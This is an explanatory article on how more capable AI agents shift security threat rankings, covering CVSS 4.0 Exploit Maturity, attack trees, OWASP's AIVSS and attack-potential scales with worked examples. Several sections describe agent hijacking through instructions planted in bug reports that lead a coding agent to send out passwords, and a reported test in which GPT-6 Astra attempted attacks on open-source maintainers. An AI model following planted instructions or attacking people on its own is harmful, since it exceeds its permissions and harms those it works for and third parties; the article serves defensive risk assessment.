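# How threat rankings change as AI agents become more capable, and how to keep them current

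## What a threat ranking is and what it assumes about the attacker

A threat ranking lists the ways a system could be harmed, in order of risk. Security teams use it to decide what to deal with first, because they have more weaknesses than they can fix at once. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and the likelihood depends heavily on who might attack. For a long time, teams could assume there were few highly skilled attackers. AI agents, which are AI models with software that lets them plan and act with little human direction, weaken that assumption.

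A hypothetical software company of 50 people runs an AI coding agent that reads bug reports, edits code and runs commands on the company's machines. The security team has listed four threats and given each a loss in dollars and a chance of occurring within a year. The figures are illustrative. "Opportunists" are attackers who use ready-made tools against whoever is easy to reach, while "experts" can find new flaws and write their own attack software.

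| Threat | Loss if it happens | Chance and yearly risk, if the attackers are opportunists | Chance and yearly risk, if the attackers are experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals a developer's password with a fake login page | $100,000 | 30%, $30,000 (1st) | 30%, $30,000 (3rd) |
| An attacker plants instructions in a public bug report, and the coding agent follows them | $200,000 | 10%, $20,000 (2nd) | 20%, $40,000 (2nd) |
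| The coding agent damages systems with no attacker involved | $500,000 | 1%, $5,000 (3rd) | 1%, $5,000 (4th) |
| An attacker uses a secret flaw in the build server, which assembles the finished product, to add malicious code | $2,000,000 | 0.1%, $2,000 (4th) | 5%, $100,000 (1st) |

The company, its software and its agent are the same in both columns. Only the assumed attacker differs, yet the build server moves from last place to first. This could happen without every attacker being an expert. If the other three rows kept their opportunist values, the build server would rank first once its chance passed 1.5%.

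The order of threats changes when AI helps with some attacks more than others, and it seems likely to help most with those that used to require rare skill. If AI instead doubled every probability in the table, the company would face twice the risk, but the order would stay the same.

### The basic terms

*Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A zero-day, such as the secret flaw in the build server, is a vulnerability that is not yet public, so defenders have had no time to prepare for it.

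A threat model describes what an organisation protects, who might attack it, what they can do and how. The team then ranks the threats in the model by giving each one a number or grade.

Severity is how bad a vulnerability is, regardless of whether anyone will use it. Many teams take it from CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. Impact is the harm a particular attack would do to a particular organisation if it succeeded. The same flaw can therefore have the same severity on an empty test machine and on the build server, but very different impacts.

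NIST's handbook divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts the attack and the chance that the attack then does harm. Both apply to a stated period, such as the next year. For deliberate attacks, assessors typically base their estimate of likelihood on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact.

The handbook lets an organisation choose how to combine the two parts of likelihood, provided that it states its rule. It may take the higher value, the lower value, or a weighted average, or use only one of the two parts. The choice matters because, if a team takes the lower value and attempts are rare, attackers could become far better at succeeding without changing the team's likelihood figure.

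### How accurate descriptions can add up to a wrong order

The order of the rows in the company's table comes from estimates about attackers, which a technical description of an attack doesn't contain. So the order could be wrong even if every row described its attack perfectly, down to the server and the flaw.

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) illustrates the point with a safe. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on branches below. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. The goal costs as much as the cheapest route to it, and a route that requires several steps costs the sum of those steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to push the bribe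 up to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The tree still has the same branches, but raising the price of one has changed which attack the owner should worry about most.

Different attackers also use different parts of the tree. Schneier wrote that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students usually will not resort to bribery or blackmail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on the same method, bases its cost figures on an attacker who must hire others for each task. For an attacker with the skills to do the work alone, hours may be a better measure than dollars. Someone with a capable AI agent may lack those skills and still not need to hire a specialist, so neither description fits them well.

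Some methods go further and remove threats from the list. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) proposes that defenders consider countermeasures only for attacks that match their adversaries' resources and objectives. NIST similarly allows organisations to drop a threat if they have identified no adversary capable of carrying it out. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a removed threat has no rating, so nobody will think to reassess it. NIST notes in a footnote to its catalogue of threats that each entry "implicitly assumes a level of adversary capability, intent, and targeting".

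Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 article from a company that evaluates the offensive skills of AI models, calls the usual assumption "attacker scarcity". Its example, also a software company with 50 people, faces little risk of an expert, targeted break-in, however weak its defences, because the experts have more valuable targets. Irregular argues that AI can change this without carrying out a whole intrusion. If AI speeds up the steps where attackers used to get stuck, such as finding a flaw and writing the exploit, each skilled operation costs less and attackers can afford more of them. The article describes one expert-level test task in some detail but gives no count of real attacks, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

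TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier*, an opinion article by a director at the security company Black Duck, makes the stronger claim that AI has eliminated attackers' need for skill and time. The article offers no data for this, and "eliminated" is surely too strong as a general statement. Its account of how teams used to reason is more useful. They assumed they had time to respond if a flaw was complicated and no exploit was public. That assumption can be wrong even when both conditions hold.

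### Capability, propensity and access

A single likelihood figure often merges three different things. Capability is what an attacker or an AI agent can do if it tries. Propensity is how often an AI agent attempts a harmful or unauthorised action when it could; for people, the corresponding term is intent. Access is what the attacker or agent can reach, including networks, accounts, data and tools. A simple way to keep them apart is to multiply them:

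chance of harm = chance of access × chance of an attempt, given access × chance of success, given an attempt

For the build server, the opportunists' figure of 0.1% might come from multiplying the chances of access, an attempt and success, at 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02. The experts' figure of 5% might come from 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4. Success is 20 times as likely, and attempts are more likely too, because an attack that now takes little effort is worth trying on a small company. Access has not changed, and it is the factor the company controls most. If taking the server off the public internet cut the chance of access from 0.5 to 0.05, the yearly risk from experts would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and the threat would drop from first place to third.

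Published scales do not always separate these factors. The top grade on NIST's scale for adversary capability requires great expertise, ample resources, and an ability to generate opportunities for attack, which depends partly on access. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) places attackers on three levels of "increasing sophistication". Those on the first can post content such as bug reports or web pages, those on the second can also publish tools for the agent, and those on the third can also intercept network traffic. These levels mostly describe what an attacker can reach, so a novice who gains an expert's skill from AI could remain on the first level, and a ranking based on the levels would not reflect the change.

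The distinction also affects how to interpret tests of AI systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An agent that does no harm in a test may therefore have been unable to, not have tried, or lacked the necessary access. These explanations have different implications for the next model, because a developer can release a more capable model while the company's access controls stay the same.

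Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that capabilities alone cannot explain or predict behaviour, and that this is most obvious with agents. They provide test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. The mathematics differs from that of a capability test, where more capability makes success on a task more likely, because a propensity has a suitable range. For instance, an agent with too much risk aversion might leave its work unfinished, and one with too little might delete files without asking. However, these are general tendencies, and the battery does not supply a rate of harmful attempts that a security team could put into the formula above.

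Regulators and developers have begun to treat the three factors separately. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's voluntary code of practice asks AI developers to examine a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances". Affordances include the degree of human oversight and are close to what access means here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* announcement, from November 2026, describes a model that can find exploitable flaws. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope researchers set and is making it available to trusted defenders. A capability rating covers only what the model can do. Even the Critical cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's *Safety overview*, describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

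### Three places for an AI agent in a threat model

An AI agent can appear in a threat model in three places:

- A tool that an attacker uses: a criminal has an agent write an exploit for the company's build server.
- A system that an outsider manipulates: a stranger hides instructions in a bug report, and the company's own coding agent sends out its passwords.
- An adversary in its own right: GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software during testing, as Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported.

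All three appear in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It sought comments on agents that outsiders attack or tamper with, and on uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten security, but excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that existing security practice will need to adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes similar distinctions, with separate tests for jailbreaks (in which users get a model past its safeguards), malicious instructions from outsiders, and the model's own misaligned behaviour.

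The places differ in who supplies the intent, the capability and the access. When a human attacker uses an agent as a tool, the attacker supplies the intent and still has to gain access, while the agent adds capability. The agent's propensities matter mainly because it may refuse to help.

An outsider who manipulates the company's agent supplies the intent but relies on the agent's capability and the access the company has already given it. NIST calls this agent hijacking. The attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent may read. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes the most cautious assumption, that a successful attacker fully controls the agent's later choice of tools. Under that assumption, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

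Estimates of how often hijacking works also depend on assumptions about the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. Competitors knew more about the agent's conversation and tools than real attackers usually do, which made their task easier, but they had only one turn and could not adapt to the agent's reply. A success rate from this competition could therefore be too high or too low for the company's second threat.

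When the agent is the adversary, the relevant propensity and capability are the agent's own, and its access starts with whatever the company has granted it. Threat models often don't treat the agent as an adversary. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that agents are "benign but fallible". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes harm without an outside attacker, but calls it "benign failure", a category that covers model errors and feedback loops. NIST's 2012 handbook predates these agents, and its sample taxonomy lists individuals, groups, organisations and states as adversaries. The handbook treats software as something that can fail, and rates how far the effects spread but not capability or intent.

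A team that classifies its agent's misconduct as software failure therefore has no capability rating to raise when it installs a more capable agent. In the company's table, the third threat has a 1% chance whichever outsiders the team assumes. If the agent's own behaviour raised that to 10%, the yearly risk would be $50,000, and the threat would rank first even if the only outside attackers were opportunists.

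The owner of a threat ranking therefore has to decide which ratings should change as AI capability grows, and how to tell when to change them. NIST's handbook gives only general guidance on the second question. It says the usefulness of any risk assessment is "bounded in time" and advises organisations to monitor their adversaries' capability and intent, but it leaves them to decide how often, and after what kind of event, to update their ratings.

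## Where attacker skill enters the CVSS severity score

Many security teams patch the vulnerabilities with the highest CVSS scores first. The scale is maintained by FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams. In the current version, CVSS 4.0, attacker skill affects the score mainly through a metric called Exploit Maturity, and only if the team fills that metric in. Some security practitioners now argue that AI has made CVSS scores too low, because the scores are based on the assumption that attackers need skill. They mostly have another metric in mind, Attack Complexity, which is the wrong one for version 4.0.

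CVSS applies only to flaws that someone has found and described. The secret flaw in the software company's build server has no score until a researcher or vendor learns of it, so a ranking built on CVSS alone would leave that threat out.

### What goes into a score

The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), sorts the metrics into four groups:

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself. Five of them cover how an attacker exploits it: Attack Vector (from where), Attack Complexity (past which defences), Attack Requirements (under which conditions), Privileges Required and User Interaction. Six more cover the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, on the vulnerable system and on other systems.
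- The Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published code that exploits it.
- Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. A team can lower it for a server behind a firewall, for example, or for one that holds nothing important.
- Supplemental metrics add context, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, but never change the score.

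Vendors and public databases usually supply the Base metrics and leave the Threat and Environmental metrics to the organisation that uses the software. If the organisation leaves those blank, the calculation defaults to the worst case. A score from Base metrics alone therefore treats every flaw as though attackers already had a working exploit for it. But FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, reports that only 3 to 5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

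NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, assesses Base metrics but not Threat metrics. A team that copies its CVSS 4.0 scores has never lowered a flaw's score for lack of an exploit, so AI can't make those scores too low by making exploits easier to obtain. But the team can't tell from these scores which flaws attackers can exploit today.

### How the wording on skill changed

Attacker skill was once part of the Base score. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, describes a metric called Access Complexity with three levels. One example for the lowest level is an attack that takes little skill to perform by hand. A scorer could reasonably conclude that an attack requiring rare skill belonged on a higher level, which lowered the severity score. If later versions had kept that wording, AI would be a direct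 reason to rescore many old flaws.

In CVSS version 3.1, FIRST (2019) told scorers to assume that the attacker has "advanced knowledge of the weaknesses of the target system", including its general configuration and default defences. An attack was no longer complex just because few people understood the target. The definition of High complexity still included conditions beyond the attacker's control and measurable effort in preparing or carrying out the attack.

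In version 4.0, FIRST goes further and asks scorers to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability", however it was obtained. If an exploit works every time, attack complexity is Low, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". It is High only if the attacker must get past a security mechanism or obtain a secret specific to the target, such as an encryption key. The time and number of attempts an attack takes don't affect the rating.

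FIRST also moved some conditions out of the Attack Complexity metric. Version 3.1 gave the same High rating to attacks that had to defeat address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, and attacks that had to win a race condition by hitting a brief moment when the software is vulnerable. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that attacks that defeat ASLR are far harder to engineer. Version 4.0 keeps ASLR under Attack Complexity and puts race conditions under the new Attack Requirements metric.

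### Assumptions about attackers that remain in version 4.0

Two metrics that change the score still depend on assumptions about who the attackers are. One is Attack Vector, which gives a higher score to flaws that attackers can exploit from further away. FIRST justifies this by assuming that more people could attack across a network than could physically reach the device. AI does little to change that, because it may increase the number of capable attackers on the internet but doesn't give more of them physical access. The order of the metric's four values should therefore stay the same.

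Exploit Maturity depends much more directly on skill. According to FIRST, public exploit code or instructions that are easy to use increase the number of potential attackers "by including those who are unskilled". Almost the same sentence appears in the version 2 guide by Mell and colleagues, so this reasoning did not change when the complexity metric was rewritten. By the same logic, if no exploit is public, unskilled people can't attack, and the score falls.

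We can calculate the size of that fall from an example in FIRST's implementation guide. In the example, anyone who can reach a network device over the internet can take full control of it, without a password or any help from a user. The vector, the string of letters that records each metric's value, gives all five exploitation metrics their most severe value. It rates all three kinds of harm as High for the device itself and None for other systems. The Base score is 9.3. The table gives the official calculator's results for this vector and for the same vector with High complexity.

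| Exploit Maturity | Score with Low Attack Complexity | Score with High Attack Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, or left undefined | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Proof-of-Concept (exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks) | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Unreported (no known attacks or public exploit code) | 8.1 | 7.2 |

When complexity is Low, the score is 1.2 points lower if no exploit is known. That drop moves the flaw from the Critical band (9.0 and above) to the High band, so a team with a separate deadline for each band would have longer to patch it. Changing complexity from High to Low adds only 0.1 points if the team leaves Exploit Maturity undefined, and 0.9 if it has entered Unreported.

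These differences depend on the rest of the vector. When the device in FIRST's example sits behind a firewall, adding an intrusion prevention system raises attack complexity to High and cuts the score from 8.7 to 7.7. In a more heavily protected version, where the attacker also needs high privileges and the active help of a user, the score is 5.4 with Exploit Maturity undefined and 2.0 with Unreported. So the score can drop by more than three points when no exploit has been reported, and the drop can be largest on systems that already look safe.

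A third assumption appears in Automatable, a Supplemental metric that records whether attackers can reliably automate four steps across many targets: finding them, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. One reason FIRST gives for answering "no" is that preparing the exploit "requires human direction for each target". An AI agent might be able to supply that direction, which would change the answer to "yes". Agents probably affect this metric more plainly than any other, but it doesn't change the score, so a team would have to look at it separately.

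### Should AI turn High complexity into Low?

The penetration-testing firm Secure Ideas argues that every High complexity rating now "deserves scrutiny" and that many should become Low. Its evidence is one of its own tests, in which a tester using AI coding tools took under five hours to build a decoder for a client's custom protocol and encoding. He estimates that this would previously have taken days and that he would probably have skipped it. TechRadar's opinion article claims only that complexity no longer guarantees defenders a delay, and doesn't recommend changing any ratings.

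Secure Ideas quotes the definition from version 3.1, and its argument has some merit for that version, because the definition mentions effort and AI can reduce effort. The argument doesn't apply to version 4.0. If an exploit has to defeat ASLR, that defence is still in place when an AI model writes the code to defeat it. The rating describes the obstacle, so it is the same for a novice, an expert and a novice with an AI agent. If the flaw were re-rated as Low, other teams would take that to mean the obstacle doesn't exist.

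The decoder is also a doubtful example of High complexity. Version 4.0 assumes that the attacker has detailed knowledge of the vulnerable system, and it defines a secret as information that no amount of reconnaissance could reveal. The tester worked out the encoding by studying the traffic, so the encoding was probably never a secret in this sense. The test shows that AI saved an expert a good deal of time, but it had no comparison run without AI and doesn't show what an unskilled attacker could have done.

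AI could properly change a complexity rating in one way. If someone used it to find a new route to the same flaw that avoided ASLR, the old rating would be wrong and the analyst should correct it. The new route would justify the correction, even if a person had found the route without AI.

Secure Ideas and TechRadar can still be right about risk. A team that postponed patches for every flaw rated High complexity, because it assumed few attackers could exploit them, should reconsider that policy. The rating can stay the same, because the team's mistake was using a description of the flaw to predict how soon someone would exploit it.

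### Why the argument does apply to Exploit Maturity

The Exploit Maturity discount is based on the reasoning that only skilled attackers can exploit a flaw without public code, and there are few of them, so an attack is less likely. AI weakens the first step of this reasoning if a widely available model can turn a public description of a flaw into a working exploit, because unskilled attackers would then have less need for published code.

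TechRadar's article similarly argues that clear documentation and an exposed system should be enough to raise a flaw's priority, even if nobody has published an exploit. That rule is reasonable for flaws that a model can exploit from their descriptions, but some descriptions are too thin, some models refuse to help, and some exploits need a copy of the target for testing. Controlled tests are needed to find out how often AI succeeds, because the wording of CVSS doesn't show this.

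This effect can change the order of a ranking. Suppose the software company's build server faces the internet and has a newly published flaw with the vector above, for which no exploit is known. It scores 8.1. A second server, behind a firewall, has a flaw with the same Base metrics that attackers are already exploiting, and it scores 8.7. The team would patch the second server first. If any attacker could have an AI model write the missing exploit, there would no longer be a reason to lower the build server's score. It would then score 9.3 and move ahead of the second server.

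Removing the discount still wouldn't settle which server to patch first, because it treats the two cases the same, and real attacks are better evidence of danger than possible ones. The team might do better to consider both that attackers are using one exploit now and that they could probably produce the other.

FIRST set the CVSS 4.0 scores, released on 1 November 2023, by asking experts which combinations of metrics were more severe. The size of the discount, the gap between 8.1 and 9.3, therefore reflects how much difference a missing exploit seemed to make to those experts at the time. New threat intelligence can move a flaw from one row of the table to another, but only a revision of the standard, or a local rule that departs from it, could narrow the gap between the rows.

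### Does a general AI model make a flaw "Attacked"?

A literal reading of the specification might remove the discount without any revision. A flaw counts as Attacked if there are reports of attacks, successful or not, or if there are "solutions to simplify attempts to exploit the vulnerability", whether public or private. FIRST's example is an exploit toolkit. An AI model that writes exploits on request also simplifies such attempts, so it might qualify.

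Some summaries of the standard don't allow for this. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, an account of the 4.0 preview by the product security company Finite State, describes Attacked as documented use by threat actors and doesn't mention tools. The security company Rapid7 (2023) took a broader view a few months before the final release. The first of the three things it listed to assess under Exploit Maturity was the current state of exploit techniques, with advances in machine learning as an example. The metric's opening definition also refers to exploit techniques. But the metric has no separate value for them, so an analyst who takes Rapid7's advice has to decide where to record the result.

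The main argument against counting a general model is that the existence of a capable one would then make every well-described flaw Attacked. Few flaws could be Proof-of-Concept or Unreported, and the metric would stop distinguishing between flaws. The text also refers to attempts to exploit "the vulnerability", in the singular, and a toolkit contains exploits for particular flaws, so FIRST presumably had similarly specific tools in mind.

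A private tool is also enough to rate a flaw Attacked, but the conditions for Unreported mention only publicly available tools. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for finding exploitable flaws, is available to trusted defenders but not to the public. An analyst could rate a flaw Attacked because this model exists, or disregard the model, depending on which passage they rely on.

A middle course is to ask for evidence about the particular flaw. If a tester gives a widely available model the public description and the model produces a working exploit, it has demonstrably simplified attempts to exploit that flaw, and Attacked seems a defensible value. If nobody has run that test, the model's general ability isn't enough to justify Attacked. This keeps the metric informative, but most small companies can't test every new vulnerability this way.

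FIRST's implementation guide doesn't resolve the question. For evidence of exploits, FIRST points to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and to collections of exploit code such as Metasploit and ExploitDB. A team that follows this advice will record a flaw as Unreported until an attack or exploit code appears in one of its sources. The guide also lets each organisation decide how often to update the metric. Until FIRST clarifies the definition, two careful teams could score the same flaw 8.1 and 9.3 on the same day, and both could cite the specification. Teams should at least record which reading they used.

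A cautious team could avoid the problem by leaving Exploit Maturity undefined, which gives the same score as setting it to Attacked. But then the flaws attackers are using today would get no more attention than thousands of others with similar Base metrics.

### Older objections to the formula

Critics questioned the arithmetic of CVSS well before they were considering AI. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, argued that nobody had justified the version 3 formula, formally or with data. The metrics are ordinal, meaning that High is worse than Low but not by any particular amount. The formula nevertheless turned these grades into numbers and multiplied them, and its designers hadn't explained where the numbers came from.

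NIST's report IR 8409, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), tested the equation against the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. NIST collected their judgements about which combinations of metrics were more severe, then measured how far the equation's scores were from the nearest set of scores consistent with those judgements. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The equation therefore summarises its maintainers' beliefs well, but the test doesn't show whether they are right about attackers. The equation would reproduce any outdated belief about attacker skill that they all shared.

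Howland was harsher in *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* (2023). He objected to the unexplained formula and to inconsistencies in the specification, and found no correlation between a vulnerability's score and whether attackers exploit it. He concluded that CVSS does not meaningfully measure severity, let alone risk.

For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula. It grouped the roughly 15 million possible combinations of the metrics that affect the score into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets with each other, and FIRST used the Elo method, which ranks chess players from their game results, to rank the sets from these comparisons. Only five members of a group of more than 30 then marked the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, and FIRST averaged their answers. The new method is much easier to inspect than the old formula, but it still depends on expert opinion.

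FIRST responds to the complaint about risk by saying that critics and users expect the wrong thing from the Base score, which measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. It said this in 2019 and repeated it for version 4.0. The response is fair for the Base score, and it explains why a poor correlation with exploitation doesn't by itself prove that the severity ratings are wrong.

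The argument that CVSS measures only severity is less convincing for the full score. FIRST's specification says that Exploit Maturity measures "the likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked", and likelihood is one of the two parts of risk. The user guide also says that a score with all three scoring groups filled in is much closer to risk. The argument therefore can't excuse an assumption about attackers that enters through Exploit Maturity.

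Earlier versions also encouraged the use that FIRST now warns against. In the version 2 guide, Mell and colleagues wrote that scores adjusted for an organisation's environment would represent its "actual risk", and the payment card industry adopted a rule that merchants' systems must have no vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Security Boulevard's *CVSS Is Officially Dead* (2026) reports that on 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revoked the directive that had required federal civilian agencies to use CVSS when deciding what to patch. In the replacement directive, CISA asks them to prioritise by risk. "Dead" is an exaggeration, since the change removes only one government's requirement and the scores are still widely used elsewhere.

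### What AIVSS adds for AI agents

A more basic problem is that agents don't fit the roles CVSS defines. FIRST's glossary defines an attacker as "a human person" and a user as an authorised human person, so an agent that damages its own company's systems is neither.

Even an ordinary prompt injection is hard to score on User Interaction, the metric for whether a user takes part in the attack. If the software company's coding agent reads bug reports unattended and one contains hidden instructions, an analyst could answer that no user took part, because the metric concerns human users. But the specification also mentions processes that a user has started, and a developer may have started the agent.

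In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan looked for a wider mismatch between scoring systems and attacks on language models. They had three language models score 56 attacks with CVSS and three other systems, then averaged and rounded the answers. The scores barely differed from one attack to the next, which the researchers took as a sign that the metrics suit such attacks poorly. But averaging and rounding tend to hide differences, so the method may have contributed to the result. The study also had no independent measure of how severe the attacks were.

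OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, has a project to fill the gap. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 Base score and adds ten factors that describe the agent: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning towards goals, awareness of context, and opacity. An assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, so the ten factors total between 0 and 10.

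Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied AIVSS version 0.5 to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. They used this formula:

AIVSS = (CVSS Base score + sum of the ten factors) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

Neither multiplier can exceed 1. The researchers set threat maturity at 0.97, the value for attacks that someone has demonstrated but nobody has seen in real use, and mitigation at 1, meaning no protection. In one threat, an attacker plants misleading content that the agent reads before the customer approves a purchase. Its CVSS score is 8.3 and its factors add up to 6.5. The average of the two is 7.4, and multiplying by 0.97 gives an AIVSS score of 7.2.

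The result is lower than the CVSS score, although the factors are meant to represent the danger that the agent adds, because AIVSS averages the CVSS score with the factor total. Another threat, in which an agent reuses a valid payment authorisation, falls from 8.9 in CVSS to 6.3 in AIVSS because its factors total only 4. They would need to total 9.5 out of 10 to keep the score at 8.9. When several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the factor for interaction between agents rises from 0 to 1 and the score rises to 6.7. The factors can therefore put two agent designs in a sensible order, but comparing AIVSS 0.5 scores with the CVSS scores of ordinary flaws would make most agent threats rank lower.

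Later versions appear to correct this. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and OWASP's document now bases the score on a principle of amplification. Spektion, a security vendor, describes the CVSS Base score as a floor that the agent's factors raise before adjustments for threats and mitigations. OWASP also warns about ordinal scales, as CERT/CC did for CVSS. An agent with a tool-use score of 1 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous in that respect as one with 0.5, so small differences between totals mean little.

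None of the ten factors measures how good the agent is at attacking. Suppose the software company replaces the model behind its coding agent with a much stronger one and keeps the same tools, memory and permissions. The new model might be able to find and exploit a flaw in the build server that the old one could not, yet most of the factors would stay the same. Planning and awareness of context might go up, but these are general abilities, and a factor that has reached 1 cannot go any higher.

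The skill of outside attackers is also missing. Aviv and colleagues list 18 capabilities an adversary might have. Fourteen concern access and four concern knowledge, such as which model the agent uses, so the list would not distinguish an expert from a novice with the same access and knowledge. The threat maturity multiplier could indirectly reflect easier exploitation, but it can raise scores only slightly in their assessment. Increasing it from 0.97 to its maximum would raise the misleading-content threat's score from 7.2 to 7.4.

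AIVSS can still help a team compare two ways of deploying the same agent. To tell whether a stronger model changes the threat ranking, the team needs a measure that scores attacker expertise directly, such as attack potential.

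## Scales that score the attacker's effort, and how their order can reverse

Attack potential is a points score for the effort an attack needs, with more points for harder attacks. Expertise has its own entry in the score, so when AI starts to supply the expertise, a team can lower that entry and check whether the rating changes. Depending on how the scale combines its entries, better attackers can change the order of threats or change only the entries, leaving every rating the same.

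### How the points add up

The approach comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In its methodology (Common Criteria, 2022), evaluators play an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential and try to break the product. For each flaw they could exploit, they record the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit it. A product tested at the Moderate level fails if an attacker with Moderate potential or less could exploit a flaw in it. If a flaw is beyond a Moderate attacker, evaluators report it as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass.

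Residual vulnerabilities are a good place to look for outdated ratings, because the product passed on the assumption that its attackers would not be capable enough to exploit them. Common Criteria allows for attackers to improve, noting that vulnerability information and sophisticated tools on the internet can substantially raise an attacker's potential. An AI model that writes attack tools would be one such tool.

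ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, offers a version of this scale as one of three ways to rate an attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list its example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day (0), a week (1), a month (4), six months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), several experts (8) |
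| Knowledge of the target | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), several bespoke items (9) |

The team adds up the five values. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, which is an easy attack. Feasibility is medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. The team then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If several routes lead to the same harm, the team can use the rating of the easiest one.

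The steps between levels are very uneven. The standard is meant for vehicles, but its arithmetic works for any target. Suppose an expert would need up to six months to find and exploit the secret flaw in the software company's build server, using public information, ordinary computers and unlimited access over the internet. The attack would score 17 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 23, which is low feasibility. If AI let a layman do the same work no faster, the total would fall to 17, or medium. If AI instead let the expert finish within a month, it would fall to 10, or high. On this scale, an AI model that only speeds up experts could matter more than one that turns novices into experts.

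A real gain in speed can also have little effect on the score. For example, Secure Ideas built its decoder in hours instead of days, but going from a week to a day changes the score by only one point.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The European Union's certification scheme uses a more detailed scale for smartcards. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tells evaluators to score every attack twice. The first score, for identification, covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. The second, for exploitation, covers the effort of repeating it on another card. ENISA separates the two scores because people who rely on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone has published a script for it.

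Evaluators assume that the first attacker writes down every step and a different attacker follows the instructions. ENISA describes this as the worst case, since rival criminal groups might not share their methods. AI could make sharing less important, because a second group with a capable model might be able to recreate the attack without the instructions.

AI should mainly reduce the effort of finding an attack. A complete script already removes most of the difficulty of carrying one out, so AI can reduce that effort less. The table applies ENISA's points to a hypothetical attack that needs only public information and a few sample cards.

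| | Finding it without AI | Finding it with AI | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month (5) | Under a day (1) | Under a day (3) |
| Expertise | Expert (5) | Proficient (2) | Proficient (2) |
| Equipment | Standard (1) | Standard (1) | Standard (2) |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 7 |

ENISA adds the two scores together. Without AI the total is 18, and the card counts as resistant to a Basic attacker. With AI the total is 11, which is below the lowest band, so the card gets no rating. The sum doesn't show that the whole drop comes from the score for finding the attack. A team that ranks threats would do better to keep the two scores separate, because someone has to find an attack only once, but repeating it takes effort for every victim.

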